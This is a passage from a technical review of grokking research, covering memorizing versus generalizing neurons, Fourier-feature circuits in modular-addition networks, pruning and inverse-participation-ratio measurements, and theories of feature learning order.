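The share of networks that generalized did not change, even though individual networks switched between generalizing and not generalizing. The researchers nearly missed this because using a different number of processor threads seemed to cut the share of runs that grokked from 95% to 55%, and running on a GPU seemed to cut it to 45%. Both differences disappeared when they compared the conditions seed by seed. They conclude that theories of grokking should explain a distribution over runs, not one representative run. The interpretation that runs split between two outcomes also requires a stable share of successes, with chance deciding which runs succeed.

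### Tian's boundary between generalizing and memorizing solutions

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives the two kinds of basin mathematically for a network with one hidden layer. The output weights learn first and fit the training pairs using whatever random responses the hidden neurons give. After that, weight decay keeps a small gradient flowing back to the hidden layer. This gradient acts on each neuron separately, and the neuron's input weights w climb the energy function

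E(w) = ½ ‖ Yᵀ σ(Xw) ‖²

Here the rows of X are the training inputs, Y contains the correct answers (shifted so that each column averages zero), and σ is the neuron's nonlinear function. The energy is high when the neuron's responses correlate strongly with the answers. Training moves toward peaks of the energy, whereas in the theory of Rubin and colleagues the likely states are the low points of the action.

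For squaring neurons trained on the whole addition table with an odd modulus p, Tian proves that every local maximum is a single Fourier frequency. All these maxima have the same height, p/16, so no frequency is better than another. When the training set is a random sample of n pairs, the maxima survive with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≳ p log(p/δ)

up to a constant factor. The number of examples needed therefore grows only slightly faster than p, and the fraction of the table needed falls like log p / p. In experiments with 2,048 hidden neurons, averaged over 20 seeds, test accuracy rose from near 0 to near 1 at about the fraction that this formula predicts.

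At the opposite extreme, Tian considers a training set in which every pair has the same answer and some pairs are more common than others. For a squaring neuron, the only maximum puts all the weight on the two numbers of the most common pair. Such a neuron responds most strongly to a single training pair, which makes it a candidate for a memorizing neuron in the strict sense. With a ReLU or S-shaped function instead of squaring, the best weight vector is spread over all the pairs.

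Between these extremes, both kinds of maximum can exist at once, and Tian links this region to the semi-grokking of Varma and colleagues. In one set of experiments near the boundary, with moduli 23, 71 and 127 and 1,024 hidden neurons, lower learning rates led to generalizing solutions more often, averaged over 15 seeds. In the clearest case, with p = 127 and 3,225 training pairs (a fifth of the table), Adam found Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it found solutions that did not generalize and had much higher energy. Tian explains that small steps keep the weights inside the basin of a Fourier feature, while large steps carry them out of it to a higher maximum.

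This makes the generalizing solution metastable near the boundary. Memorization has the higher energy peak, and a network generalizes only because its training path led to the lower peak and kept it there. Tian expects that with scarce data and enough time, the weights would move to the higher peak. Varma and colleagues guessed that more time would improve many of their runs, but those runs were somewhat above the critical size, so the two expectations need not conflict.

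The theory also suggests how one network could contain both kinds of neuron. The neurons climb separately at this stage, so some could reach Fourier peaks while others reach memorizing ones. The proportions would then depend on the neurons' starting points and the step size, and no feedback would keep them in balance. Averages over seeds can't show whether this happens.

Tian's formula conflicts with one earlier result. Between p = 53 and p = 251, log p / p falls by a factor of about 3.4, so the training fraction at the boundary should fall by about as much. In the transformers of Bi and colleagues, the transition stayed near a training fraction of 0.39 over the same range of primes. The difference in architecture could explain this, as could Bi and colleagues' fixed training budget, if that budget set the boundary.

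### Three maps from 2026

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied model size instead of the amount of data. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all pairs for division modulo a prime p, with ten seeds for each combination of p and model size. They treat grokking as a race between the time a model needs to generalize and the time it needs to memorize random answers to the same number of questions.

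Song and Ye's fitted formulas imply that, for p = 113, a model with 110,000 parameters would take about 6,800 epochs to memorize and 240 to generalize, so it would generalize without delay. A model with 550,000 parameters would take about 14 epochs to memorize and 40 to generalize, so it would grok. The two times are equal at about 245,000 parameters. Across ten primes, ordering the primes by the model size at which the measured times crossed almost perfectly matched ordering them by the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller. Extrapolating the formulas, Song and Ye predicted that no model size would grok consistently beyond p ≈ 168. They still found consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

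Models generalize on both sides of this boundary and differ only in whether they memorize first, so it is not the critical dataset size. The map also gives limited information about individual runs, because Song and Ye report the shortest delay among the ten seeds. A setting therefore counts as grokking only if every seed shows a delay. If nine seeds grok and one generalizes at once, the reported delay is zero, the same as if all ten generalized at once. The average learning times leave out runs that never reach the accuracy threshold, and any half-generalizing network would be among those runs.

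Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The sweep covered 384 combinations of task, width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one seed each and a limit of 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 reached 95% test accuracy. The time they took was roughly proportional to

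D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64) · H^(−0.27)

where D is the training fraction, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and H the width. Doubling the data therefore makes grokking about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times faster.

The smallest training fraction was 30%, or about 3,830 pairs for addition, roughly twice the sizes that Varma and colleagues used. The formula can't be relied on near the critical size. According to the formula, going from 30% to 12% of the table would make grokking only about 6.5 times slower, but at 12% to 16% Varma and colleagues saw transformers stay on plateaus for millions of epochs.

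Kataria also reports that 301 of the 356 runs reached 85% accuracy, 300 reached 90%, 297 reached 95% and 287 reached 99%. Only 14 runs peaked between 85% and 99%, so most runs that generalized well did so almost completely. For the 55 runs that never reached 85%, the counts don't show which stalled at an intermediate accuracy such as 60% and which never rose above chance.

The most prominent feature of Kataria's map is a boundary in weight decay. At a strength of 1 or more, nearly all configurations grokked, whereas at 0.1 fewer than 60% did. Kataria conjectures that below the boundary memorization is a stable end point, however long training lasts. The experiment can't establish this, because it stopped at 150,000 steps and, by the formula, grokking takes about 4.4 times longer when weight decay falls from 1 to 0.1. Some of the runs that didn't grok may have needed more steps. Kataria also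 fitted a survival model, a method for events that an experiment may end too early to observe. The model assumes that the 59 runs that missed 95% would eventually reach it, which contradicts the conjecture for any of those runs below the boundary.

To test how much the seed matters, Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each. The text says grokking time varied by at most 18%, with the maximum near the boundary. But the table lists a configuration with 68% variation in which only four of the five seeds grokked. That configuration was far from the boundary, with 97% of the data and the strongest weight decay. The other configurations were each run with one seed, so there is no way to tell how many of them would also grok with some seeds and not others.

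Bi and colleagues drew a third map, for addition modulo 113, with training fraction on one axis and weight decay on the other. They label each seed as failing to memorize, memorizing only, grokking or generalizing instantly, and their main map shows the most common label at each setting. On this map, a setting where just over half the seeds grok looks the same as one where all of them do. They also plot the fraction of seeds that grok, which shows where outcomes are split, but a run at 60% test accuracy still can't be told apart from others with the same label. The edge of the grokking region moves with weight decay, whereas Varma and colleagues predicted that the critical dataset size would not. However, weaker weight decay slows grokking, which could also move the edge when training runs have a fixed length.

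Labels can hide runs with intermediate accuracy. The maps in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) classify any run that fits its training data but ends below 95% accuracy on unseen pairs as "memorization", so a network at 94% gets the same label as one at 1%.

### Which readings the sweeps can separate

Only one of the five main sweeps shows the accuracy of every individual run:

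| Sweep | Runs per setting | What it reports for a setting | How a run that ends at 60% appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | 10 | Every accuracy curve | At 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | Average accuracy | As part of an average |
| Tian | 15 or 20 | Average accuracy or outcome | As part of an average |
| Song and Ye | 10 | Shortest delay, average learning times | Missing from the average times |
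| Kataria | 1 | Time to 95% accuracy | As a run that did not grok |

Splitting across runs is the explanation that accuracy alone can test, and it is well supported as part of the explanation. Seeds end differently under the same settings, and modest differences between their critical sizes would produce a wide band of intermediate averages. But splitting can't be the whole explanation, because the run at 83% and at least five others each had intermediate accuracy when training stopped.

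For those runs, the sweeps leave the other three readings open. A network with a stable share of unspecialized neurons and a network whose neurons have all specialized on an incomplete set of frequencies could both score 83%, and accuracy curves can't distinguish them, however many seeds a sweep has. A sweep could give some evidence about unfinished training if researchers recorded how many runs had intermediate accuracy at several stopping times. If that number keeps falling as the limit is extended, at least some of those runs were unfinished. Varma and colleagues saw many runs leave a plateau, which suggests unfinished training but doesn't show whether the last six would have left too.

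Larger sweeps of the same kind would narrow the estimate of how many runs end split between memorization and generalization, but they would not show what is inside those networks. That would require measuring their neurons or training them for longer.

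## Measuring and removing individual neurons

Researchers test whether a network contains both memorizing and generalizing neurons by measuring how closely each neuron's weights match the rule, then removing neurons to see which answers change. The measurement is easy for modular addition because the generalizing neurons have Fourier features as weights.

### The inverse participation ratio

In a two-layer network for addition modulo p, each hidden neuron has three weight vectors with p entries: one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Let u be one of these vectors and û_k its Fourier amplitude at frequency k:

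û_k = Σ_x u_x · exp(−2πikx/p)

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) of u is

IPR(u) = Σ_k |û_k|⁴ / ( Σ_k |û_k|² )²

where k runs over all p frequencies. If all the amplitudes have the same size A, the IPR is pA⁴/(pA²)² = 1/p, its lowest possible value. This happens, for example, when a vector has all its weight on one number, as in the memorizing neurons that Tian derived for squaring networks. A cosine wave has two nonzero amplitudes of equal size, at k and p − k, so its IPR is 2A⁴/(2A²)² = 1/2. A vector reaches 1 only if it is constant, which is frequency zero.

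The table gives values for p = 97, calculated from the formula.

| Weight vector | IPR |
|---|---|
| All the weight on one number | 0.010 |
| Random weights | about 0.02 |
| Five frequencies of equal strength | 0.10 |
| Square wave of one frequency | about 0.33 |
| Cosine wave of one frequency | 0.50 |

Some researchers count k and p − k as one frequency, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does in a related measure of sparsity. This convention would roughly double the values in the table, so histograms from different papers are comparable only if the papers count frequencies the same way.

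A high IPR is good evidence that a neuron is periodic, but a low IPR has several possible causes. The neuron may have memorized something, or its weights may still be close to their random initial values.

### Learning the rule and the wrong answers together

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, made memorization detectable by training a network on some wrong answers. The network had 500 hidden neurons that square their input, and it learned addition modulo 97 from half of the addition table, about 4,700 pairs. The researchers replaced the correct answers for 35% of these pairs, about 1,650, with random ones. No rule predicts random answers, so the network could fit them only by memorizing.

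Without weight decay or any other regularization, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training set, which included wrong answers, and the test set, where all the answers were correct. Doshi and colleagues call this state coexistence. They averaged the IPR of each neuron's three weight vectors, and the histogram of these averages had two peaks, one at low IPR and one at high IPR. They hypothesized that the high-IPR neurons compute the rule and the low-IPR neurons store the wrong answers.

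### Removing neurons one at a time

To test this hypothesis, Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons one by one from a trained network in the coexistence state, without further training. After each removal, they measured accuracy separately on the corrupted training pairs, the clean training pairs and the test pairs.

When they removed the neurons with the lowest IPR first, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on the clean training pairs and the test pairs stayed high. Accuracy on the whole training set levelled off near 65%, the share of pairs with correct labels. When they removed the neurons with the highest IPR first, accuracy fell on the test pairs and the clean training pairs but stayed high for longer on the corrupted pairs. The low-IPR neurons were therefore mostly storing the corrupted pairs, and the network relied on the rule for many of the clean training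 pairs.

These low-IPR neurons are memorizing neurons by the definition used here, because removing them destroys the fit to particular training examples and affects little else. Doshi and colleagues removed neurons from a single network, so their result also shows that two functional groups of neurons can share one network, without the ambiguity of Rubin and colleagues' pooled histograms.

The low-IPR neurons memorize, but they can also help cancel unwanted terms from the periodic neurons. For squaring neurons with cosine weights, each neuron's contribution to an answer's score is a sum of nine terms. One term raises the score of the correct answer and adds up across neurons. The other eight have random phases and cancel only when many neurons contribute. Doshi and colleagues found that, with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons help cancel what remains of these eight terms. Removing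 these neurons hardly affects test accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores highest, but it does affect the test loss.

Doshi and colleagues also counted how many neurons a network needs to keep generalizing. They trained networks with 500 to 10,000 neurons, using a weight decay of 1 and 40 random seeds, and removed as many low-IPR neurons as they could. The number needed grew more slowly than the width, so the share needed fell. In a mixed phase, the share of specialized neurons should settle at a value between 0 and 1 as the network grows. The comparison is loose because a network may have more specialized neurons than it needs. Unlike Rubin and colleagues, they also did not rescale the noise and the data as they increased the width.

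The experiment is weaker evidence about half-generalizing networks. Its random answers force the network to memorize, whereas a training set without errors does not. The pruned network also generalized almost completely, so it did not have the middling accuracy of a network near the critical dataset size. Doshi and colleagues did map data fractions from 10% to 90%, but they labelled every run with at least 90% training accuracy and less than 90% test accuracy as "memorization", which does not distinguish half-generalizing runs from those that only memorized.

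### Weight decay, dropout and BatchNorm

Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with several kinds of regularization. At a weight decay of 5, the network still generalized but fitted only some of the wrong answers. At 15, it fitted none of them and gave the correct answers on the corrupted training pairs, so it scored about 65% on the training set and 100% on the test set. At 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank toward zero.

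The IPR histogram moved toward high values as weight decay increased, and at a weight decay of 15 the low peak had almost disappeared. Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, had a similar effect. The general rule needs at most 49 frequencies when p = 97, so a network of 500 neurons can have about ten neurons per frequency and lose a few with little harm, while stored exceptions have no such backup. With BatchNorm, which standardizes each neuron's activity over a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor, the low-IPR neurons remained, but their learned factors were small, so they contributed little to the output.

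Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay and dropout convert memorizing neurons into generalizing ones, but their histograms compare separately trained networks and don't follow any neuron through training. Wang and colleagues tracked neurons' weight norms while training on addition with 10% wrong answers. Most norms shrank toward zero, while a few grew, and the neurons whose norms grew were strongly periodic. Almost all of the force behind this growth came from the examples with correct answers. Weight decay may therefore remove many neurons and strengthen a few periodic ones rather than convert each memorizing neuron.

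The network in the pruning experiment had neither the weight decay nor the added noise that Rubin and colleagues assume in their account of phase coexistence, so it may have kept its memorizing neurons only because nothing pushed them out once it had fitted the training examples. When Doshi and colleagues trained with regularization, they saw two stages. Training and test accuracy both became high, and later training accuracy dropped suddenly to about 65% as the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized. A run stopped between the two stages would have looked like coexistence.

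Coexistence can also occur with weight decay. Wang and colleagues trained networks with a smoother activation function (GELU) and cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. Without weight decay, the networks fitted all the training answers and got 0% on the test set. At a weight decay of 0.0001, they reached almost 100% on the clean, corrupted and test pairs, but at 0.0005 they no longer fitted the wrong answers. Memorization and generalization coexisted at one of the four settings tested.

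### When one neuron does both jobs

The two groups are harder to separate in networks with ReLU neurons. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained such networks, with up to 4,097 neurons, on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of those answers wrong. They compared two ways of recovering the rule from a trained network.

In one method, they ranked the neurons by IPR, or by a measure of how strongly each can affect the output, and kept the top group that gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They also looked for the smallest group from the bottom of the ranking that could still reproduce the wrong answers. In wide networks the two groups did not overlap, which agrees with Doshi and colleagues.

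The other method kept every neuron but filtered its weights, leaving only the neuron's strongest frequency. Filtering gave near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, whereas selecting neurons improved accuracy much less. Filtering only the selected neurons did not match filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule. In these networks, a typical neuron seems to encode the rule in its strongest frequency and memorized answers in the others.

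*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found the same pattern in smaller ReLU networks and measured how it affects accuracy. The networks had 256 neurons and trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1. Training ended when accuracy on unseen pairs had not improved for 50,000 steps, or after 500,000 steps. Swaroop then built a new network by replacing each neuron's learned weights with ideal waves that had the neuron's main frequency and phases.

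| Wrong answers in training | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy with ideal waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

The networks with 10% wrong answers half-generalize in each run. Over 15 seeds, the standard deviation of their accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points, whereas a mixture of perfect and failed runs with the same average would have one of about 50 points. Given the stopping rule, most of them had probably stopped improving as well, so they are a good case for looking at the neurons.

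Swaroop measured periodicity by dividing a neuron's largest Fourier amplitude by its average amplitude, a score similar to the IPR. Random weights score 2 to 3, and a perfect cosine would score 48. With only correct answers in the training data, the scores formed two clear groups, one below 5 and the other above 7.5. As the share of wrong answers rose, the upper group shrank and intermediate scores filled the gap. In a mixture of two phases, the share of neurons in each group would change but the groups would stay distinct. Instead, the neurons became less periodic, although the ideal-wave networks show that the rule could still be extracted.

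These results may differ from those of Doshi and colleagues because of the activation function and loss. Their main network had squaring neurons and a squared-error loss, and when they replaced either one, the network needed more regularization to generalize despite the wrong answers.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

On another task, the two groups determine the network's output at different stages of training. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 values, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network has to learn those positions from 1,000 examples.

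Merrill and colleagues defined the active subnetwork as the smallest set of neurons that gives the same predictions as the full network after removing the neurons with the smallest input weights. Before grokking, the active subnetwork was dense. When test accuracy jumped, it shrank by orders of magnitude, and at the end of their five runs it had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. Eight neurons can compute the parity of three values, with one neuron for each of the 2³ combinations, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six.

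The neurons in the final sparse group were almost inactive while the network memorized, and their weights grew rapidly just before the jump. The neurons that had been active during memorization grew slightly and then died out. Both groups matter at the same time only during the changeover, so one replaces the other rather than forming a stable mixture with it. The final proportions also don't resemble a mixed phase. The six to eight neurons in the sparse group are less than 1% of the network, and if a wider network needs no more than that, their share goes to zero as the width grows. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) describes a similar change on a classification task based on a simple model of a magnet. A substantial fraction of the neurons became inactive between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, during grokking.

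The name "memorizing" doesn't fit the dense group exactly. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular arithmetic and found that, before grokking, accuracy on unseen pairs was close to zero for division but above chance for addition. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a network trained on 12 + 30 can answer 30 + 12. Before grokking, accuracy on addition matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set, so they call the early network "not exactly memorizing."

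*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that after about 1,000 steps, a two-layer network had learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero. The network later fitted the whole training set with a distorted version of the Fourier solution. A network can overfit with partly periodic weights, so a high IPR does not guarantee that a neuron helps compute the rule for all pairs.

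### Synergy between neurons

Removing one neuron at a time can miss effects that depend on several neurons together. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for such effects with a quantity called O-information. For a set Z of n variables, it is

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σ_j [ H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j) ]

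where H is the entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable or a set of variables. A positive value means that the variables mostly repeat one another (redundancy), and a negative value means that they carry information only in combination (synergy). Three copies of one random bit give Ω = 1 + 3·(1 − 1) = 1. Two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ give Ω = 2 + 3·(1 − 2) = −1, because any two of the three bits look unrelated and yet together they determine the third.

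Clauw and colleagues applied this to networks with 250 ReLU neurons trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten clusters with similar activity and searched all combinations of clusters for the most synergistic and most redundant ones. With a weight decay of 2, synergy peaked before the network generalized and then fell. With a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose, dropped, and rose again before the delayed generalization.

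Clauw and colleagues then isolated the most synergistic clusters, set all other neurons to zero and trained the clusters alone. At a weight decay of 2, the clusters grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. However, the neurons outside the clusters did not do much worse, and Clauw and colleagues call their evidence of a causal role preliminary. The experiment tests what a group of neurons can learn when trained alone, whereas the pruning experiments measure what neurons contribute to the original network. Synergy is also a property of groups, so it cannot sort individual neurons into memorizing and generalizing ones.

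### Clean labels and middling accuracy

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published neuron-by-neuron distributions for semi-grokked networks trained on correct answers only. The closest measurements are from Swaroop's clean networks, most of which generalized fully.

Two groups of neurons can form without either one memorizing, as happened in these networks. In the ReLU networks that reached nearly 100% accuracy, about 233 of the 256 neurons were periodic and the remaining 23 were not. Setting the outputs of those 23 to zero changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. They also had small output weights, so they contributed almost nothing. In networks with another activation function, SiLU, removing the neurons in the low group reduced accuracy on unseen pairs from 99.4% to 95.6%. Those neurons may have been cancelling leftover terms, as the low-IPR neurons did in the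 work of Doshi and colleagues.

A histogram can also mislead in the other direction, by counting neurons with near-zero weights as generalizing, because the IPR and the periodicity score do not depend on the size of the weights. In Swaroop's networks with squaring neurons, almost half of the neurons had input weights within 0.0001 of zero, and about 70 of these dead neurons still scored above the threshold for periodic ones. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) avoids this problem by classifying a neuron as nearly unused if the size of its outgoing weights is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

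The closest case to a half-generalizing network is addition modulo 61. Swaroop's networks trained on 30% of the table, only about 1,116 pairs, and did not reach near-perfect accuracy in a test with three seeds. Swaroop suggests that the training set was too small. The periodicity scores still formed two groups, as they did at every other modulus tested. But Swaroop reports no removal experiment for this modulus, so the less periodic neurons could be memorizing training pairs or could contribute as little as they did at p = 97.

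Removing the non-periodic neurons would help show whether they store memorized answers or are idle. Suppose a network gets every training pair right but only 60% of the test pairs. If the periodic neurons solve about 60% of all pairs and the others store the remaining training pairs, removing the others should lower training accuracy to about 60% and leave test accuracy the same or better. If the others are idle, neither accuracy should change. If every neuron carries some of the rule and some memorized answers, as in Liu and Lu's networks, both accuracies should fall.

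## Networks with only some of their Fourier features

A network may also generalize only partially if its neurons are all periodic but cover too few frequencies. The number of frequencies needed for modular addition depends on the algorithm the network uses.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out this algorithm from the weights of a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo p = 113. For a frequency k, the network places each number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum modulo p, because adding p to a number moves it k full turns around the circle. With k = 1, the number 60 sits at about 191° and 80 at about 255°. These angles add up to 446°, which is the same position as 86°, the angle of 27, and 27 is the remainder when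 60 + 80 = 140 is divided by 113.

The network takes three steps for each frequency:

1. The embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a vector, gives the cosine and sine of the angles of a and b.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for the sine. A squaring neuron gets such products directly, since (cos x + cos y)² contains 2 cos x cos y.
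3. The read-out compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c.

The logit of answer c is then the sum of cosines given earlier, now with an amplitude Aₖ for each frequency:

Σₖ Aₖ cos( 2πk(a + b − c)/p )

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. At a wrong answer, some cosines are high and others low, so they partly cancel.

With p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and p − k give the same cosine. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used only five, which they call its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When they replaced the network's logits with the best-fitting sum of these five cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Four more runs with different random seeds each used three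 or four frequencies, which varied between runs.

All five of these networks generalized almost perfectly, so learning only 5% to 9% of the available frequencies is a normal end point for this kind of network and isn't by itself a sign of partial generalization.

### How many frequencies are enough

In principle, one frequency is enough to give the right answer the largest logit. With frequency 1 and unit amplitude, the right answer has a logit of 1, and the closest wrong answers, one above and one below it, have logits of cos(2π/113) = 0.9985. The margin is therefore only 0.0015 per unit of amplitude, but it is always positive. Every other single frequency gives the same margin, because p = 113 is prime and changing the frequency only reorders the wrong answers. With frequency 14, for example, the wrong answers with the highest logits are eight places away, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short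 of a full turn.

A second frequency helps if it gives low logits to the wrong answers that get high logits from the first. Frequencies 1 and 10 together give the right answer a logit of 2 and the best wrong answer 0.998 + 0.849 = 1.848, so the margin is 0.15, about 100 times as large as with frequency 1 alone. Frequencies 1 and 2 give a margin of only 0.0077, while frequencies 1 and 31 give 0.19, close to the upper limit of about 0.20 for any pair when p = 113.

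These differences support Varma and colleagues' guess that some sets of key frequencies make more efficient circuits than others. A network with frequencies 1 and 2 needs 24 times the amplitude to get the same margin as one with frequencies 1 and 31. If its output grows with the cube of its weights, as in a network of squaring neurons, its weights must be 2.9 times as large. Two runs that have each learned two frequencies could therefore have quite different critical dataset sizes.

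A small margin is harmless as long as nothing else contributes to the logits. Near the critical dataset size, however, the memorizing part of the network also contributes, and its contribution on unseen pairs is more or less random. The next table shows how much of this noise the rule can tolerate, assuming that every cosine has an amplitude of 1 and that each of the 113 logits receives independent Gaussian noise. The last column gives the standard deviation of the noise at which about 60% of answers are still right.

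| Frequencies | Margin over the best wrong answer | Noise that leaves about 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| 14 and 35 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| All 56 | 56.5 | 20 |

Every network in the table answers all 12,769 pairs correctly without noise, and each scores 60% at some noise level. A network with 60% test accuracy could therefore have learned one frequency or all 56, and one can't tell how many without also measuring the memorizing part. Under the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the network with only frequency 1 gets about 13% of the answers right, the one with frequencies 14 and 35 gets 60%, and the one with frequencies 1 and 10 gets 96%.

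Real memorizing contributions are not independent between answers, so the figures in the last column are only a guide. The order of the rows should still hold, because almost any kind of interference must be stronger to overcome a larger margin.

### Memorization, circuit formation and clean-up

Nanda and colleagues could watch the rule compete with memorization, because they knew which frequencies the final network used. They trained it on 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs, with a weight decay of 1, and saved the weights throughout. They then measured two losses on the saved networks:

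- The restricted loss keeps the key frequencies in the logits, together with a constant term, and removes everything else. It is low when the rule alone gives good answers.
- The excluded loss removes only the key frequencies, and they measured it on the training pairs. It is low when the network can fit those pairs without the rule. Memorization should spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them hardly affects it.

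The two losses divide the run into three stages. In the first 1,400 epochs, the training loss and the excluded loss fell while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorizing. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network increasingly relied on the rule, even for pairs it had already memorized. Nanda and colleagues call this stage circuit formation. The last stage, clean-up, ran from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the weights concentrated much more on a few frequencies. The test loss fell suddenly only in this stage.

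A network can thus have learned most of the rule while its test accuracy is still low. When Nanda and colleagues removed all but the five key frequencies from the logits of partly trained networks, accuracy improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up that extends the method to other mathematical groups, describes what was removed as "noise" from the memorized algorithm, which interferes with the general one until clean-up.

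Varma and colleagues found a similar gap in a randomly chosen grokking run. The trigonometric part of the right answer's logit overtook the memorizing part by about step 1,500, but the test loss began to fall only at about step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. Their way of separating the two parts overstates the trigonometric part, so it may have overtaken the memorizing part somewhat later than step 1,500.

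An unfinished run that stops during clean-up could have intermediate test accuracy and a complete set of key frequencies. A histogram of its neurons might still show many strongly periodic ones. In the fully trained network, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons.

The restricted loss uses key frequencies chosen from the final network, so it misses any frequency that grows for a while and then disappears. To avoid depending on the final network, Nanda and colleagues also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies separately and took the largest value, which gave broadly similar curves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) doesn't single out particular frequencies, but measures how many frequencies a layer's weights are spread across. In modular addition,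 this number falls as grokking progresses.

### Features learned one after another

Some theories predict that a network learns its features in sequence, so it would have only some of them for much of its training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) develops such a theory for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. It treats each neuron as either dormant, with weights too small to affect the output, or active.

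The dormant neurons respond to what the active ones have left unlearned. Each has a utility, which measures how well its output correlates with the remaining error. Its weights first turn toward the direction with the highest utility, while their overall size r barely changes. The size then grows slowly, and faster the larger it already is. For squaring neurons the equation is

dr/dt ∝ U r²

where U is the utility. A neuron that starts at a small size r₀ therefore takes a time of about 1/(U r₀), up to a constant, to become active. During this wait the loss is flat. When the neuron becomes active, the loss drops, the active neurons settle into a new balance, and the remaining dormant neurons turn toward whatever is still missing.

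Kunin and colleagues applied this to modular addition with a general input encoding. Each number is a cyclic shift of one template vector, and the network must output the template shifted by the sum. They show that the best direction for a dormant neuron is a cosine at the template's strongest frequency, and that its utility grows with the cube of that frequency's coefficient. The network therefore learns the frequencies in decreasing order of strength, and learning a frequency with coefficient x̂ lowers the loss by |x̂|²/p.

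The experiment used p = 20 and a template with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. By the formula, the loss starts at 6.56, drops to 1.56 when the network learns the first frequency, then to 0.31 with the second and zero with the third. The waits before the three drops are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64 if the dormant neurons stay at their starting size. In practice they grow a little during the earlier waits, which shortens the later ones. The loss of the trained 18-neuron network followed these steps closely.

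So the theory predicts plateaus in training loss, and very long ones for weak features. But the network trains on all p² pairs, which leaves no test set, and it doesn't memorize first. The theory therefore cannot explain why test accuracy would stay at a middling level on a small training set.

It is also less informative about the usual version of the task, where each number is an arbitrary symbol. The template then has a single nonzero entry, so all its frequencies have equal strength. With p = 113, each of the 56 frequencies removes 1.8% of the loss, and the random initial weights determine the order in which the network learns them. A group of neurons that starts out 10% larger than another becomes active only about 10% sooner, so the steps are likely to overlap. Accuracy would not follow the staircase either, because once the first frequency is active, the right answer already has the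 highest logit for every pair, by a margin of 0.0015 per unit of amplitude. Any intermediate accuracy at that stage would come from other small contributions to the logits, such as those of neurons that are still growing.

Kunin and colleagues' theorem that the strongest frequency is the only local maximum of the utility seems too strong. Their utility is a sum over frequencies, and each term is a product of three weights. If a neuron fully aligned with a weak frequency moves a small distance ε toward the strongest one, it gains utility of order ε³ and loses utility of order ε², so it should stay at the weak frequency. Some neurons would then align with weak frequencies from the start, but they would grow more slowly, so the predicted order of frequencies should still hold. Local maxima at weak frequencies would also fit Tian's proof that, for arbitrary symbols, every frequency is a local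 maximum of a similar function.

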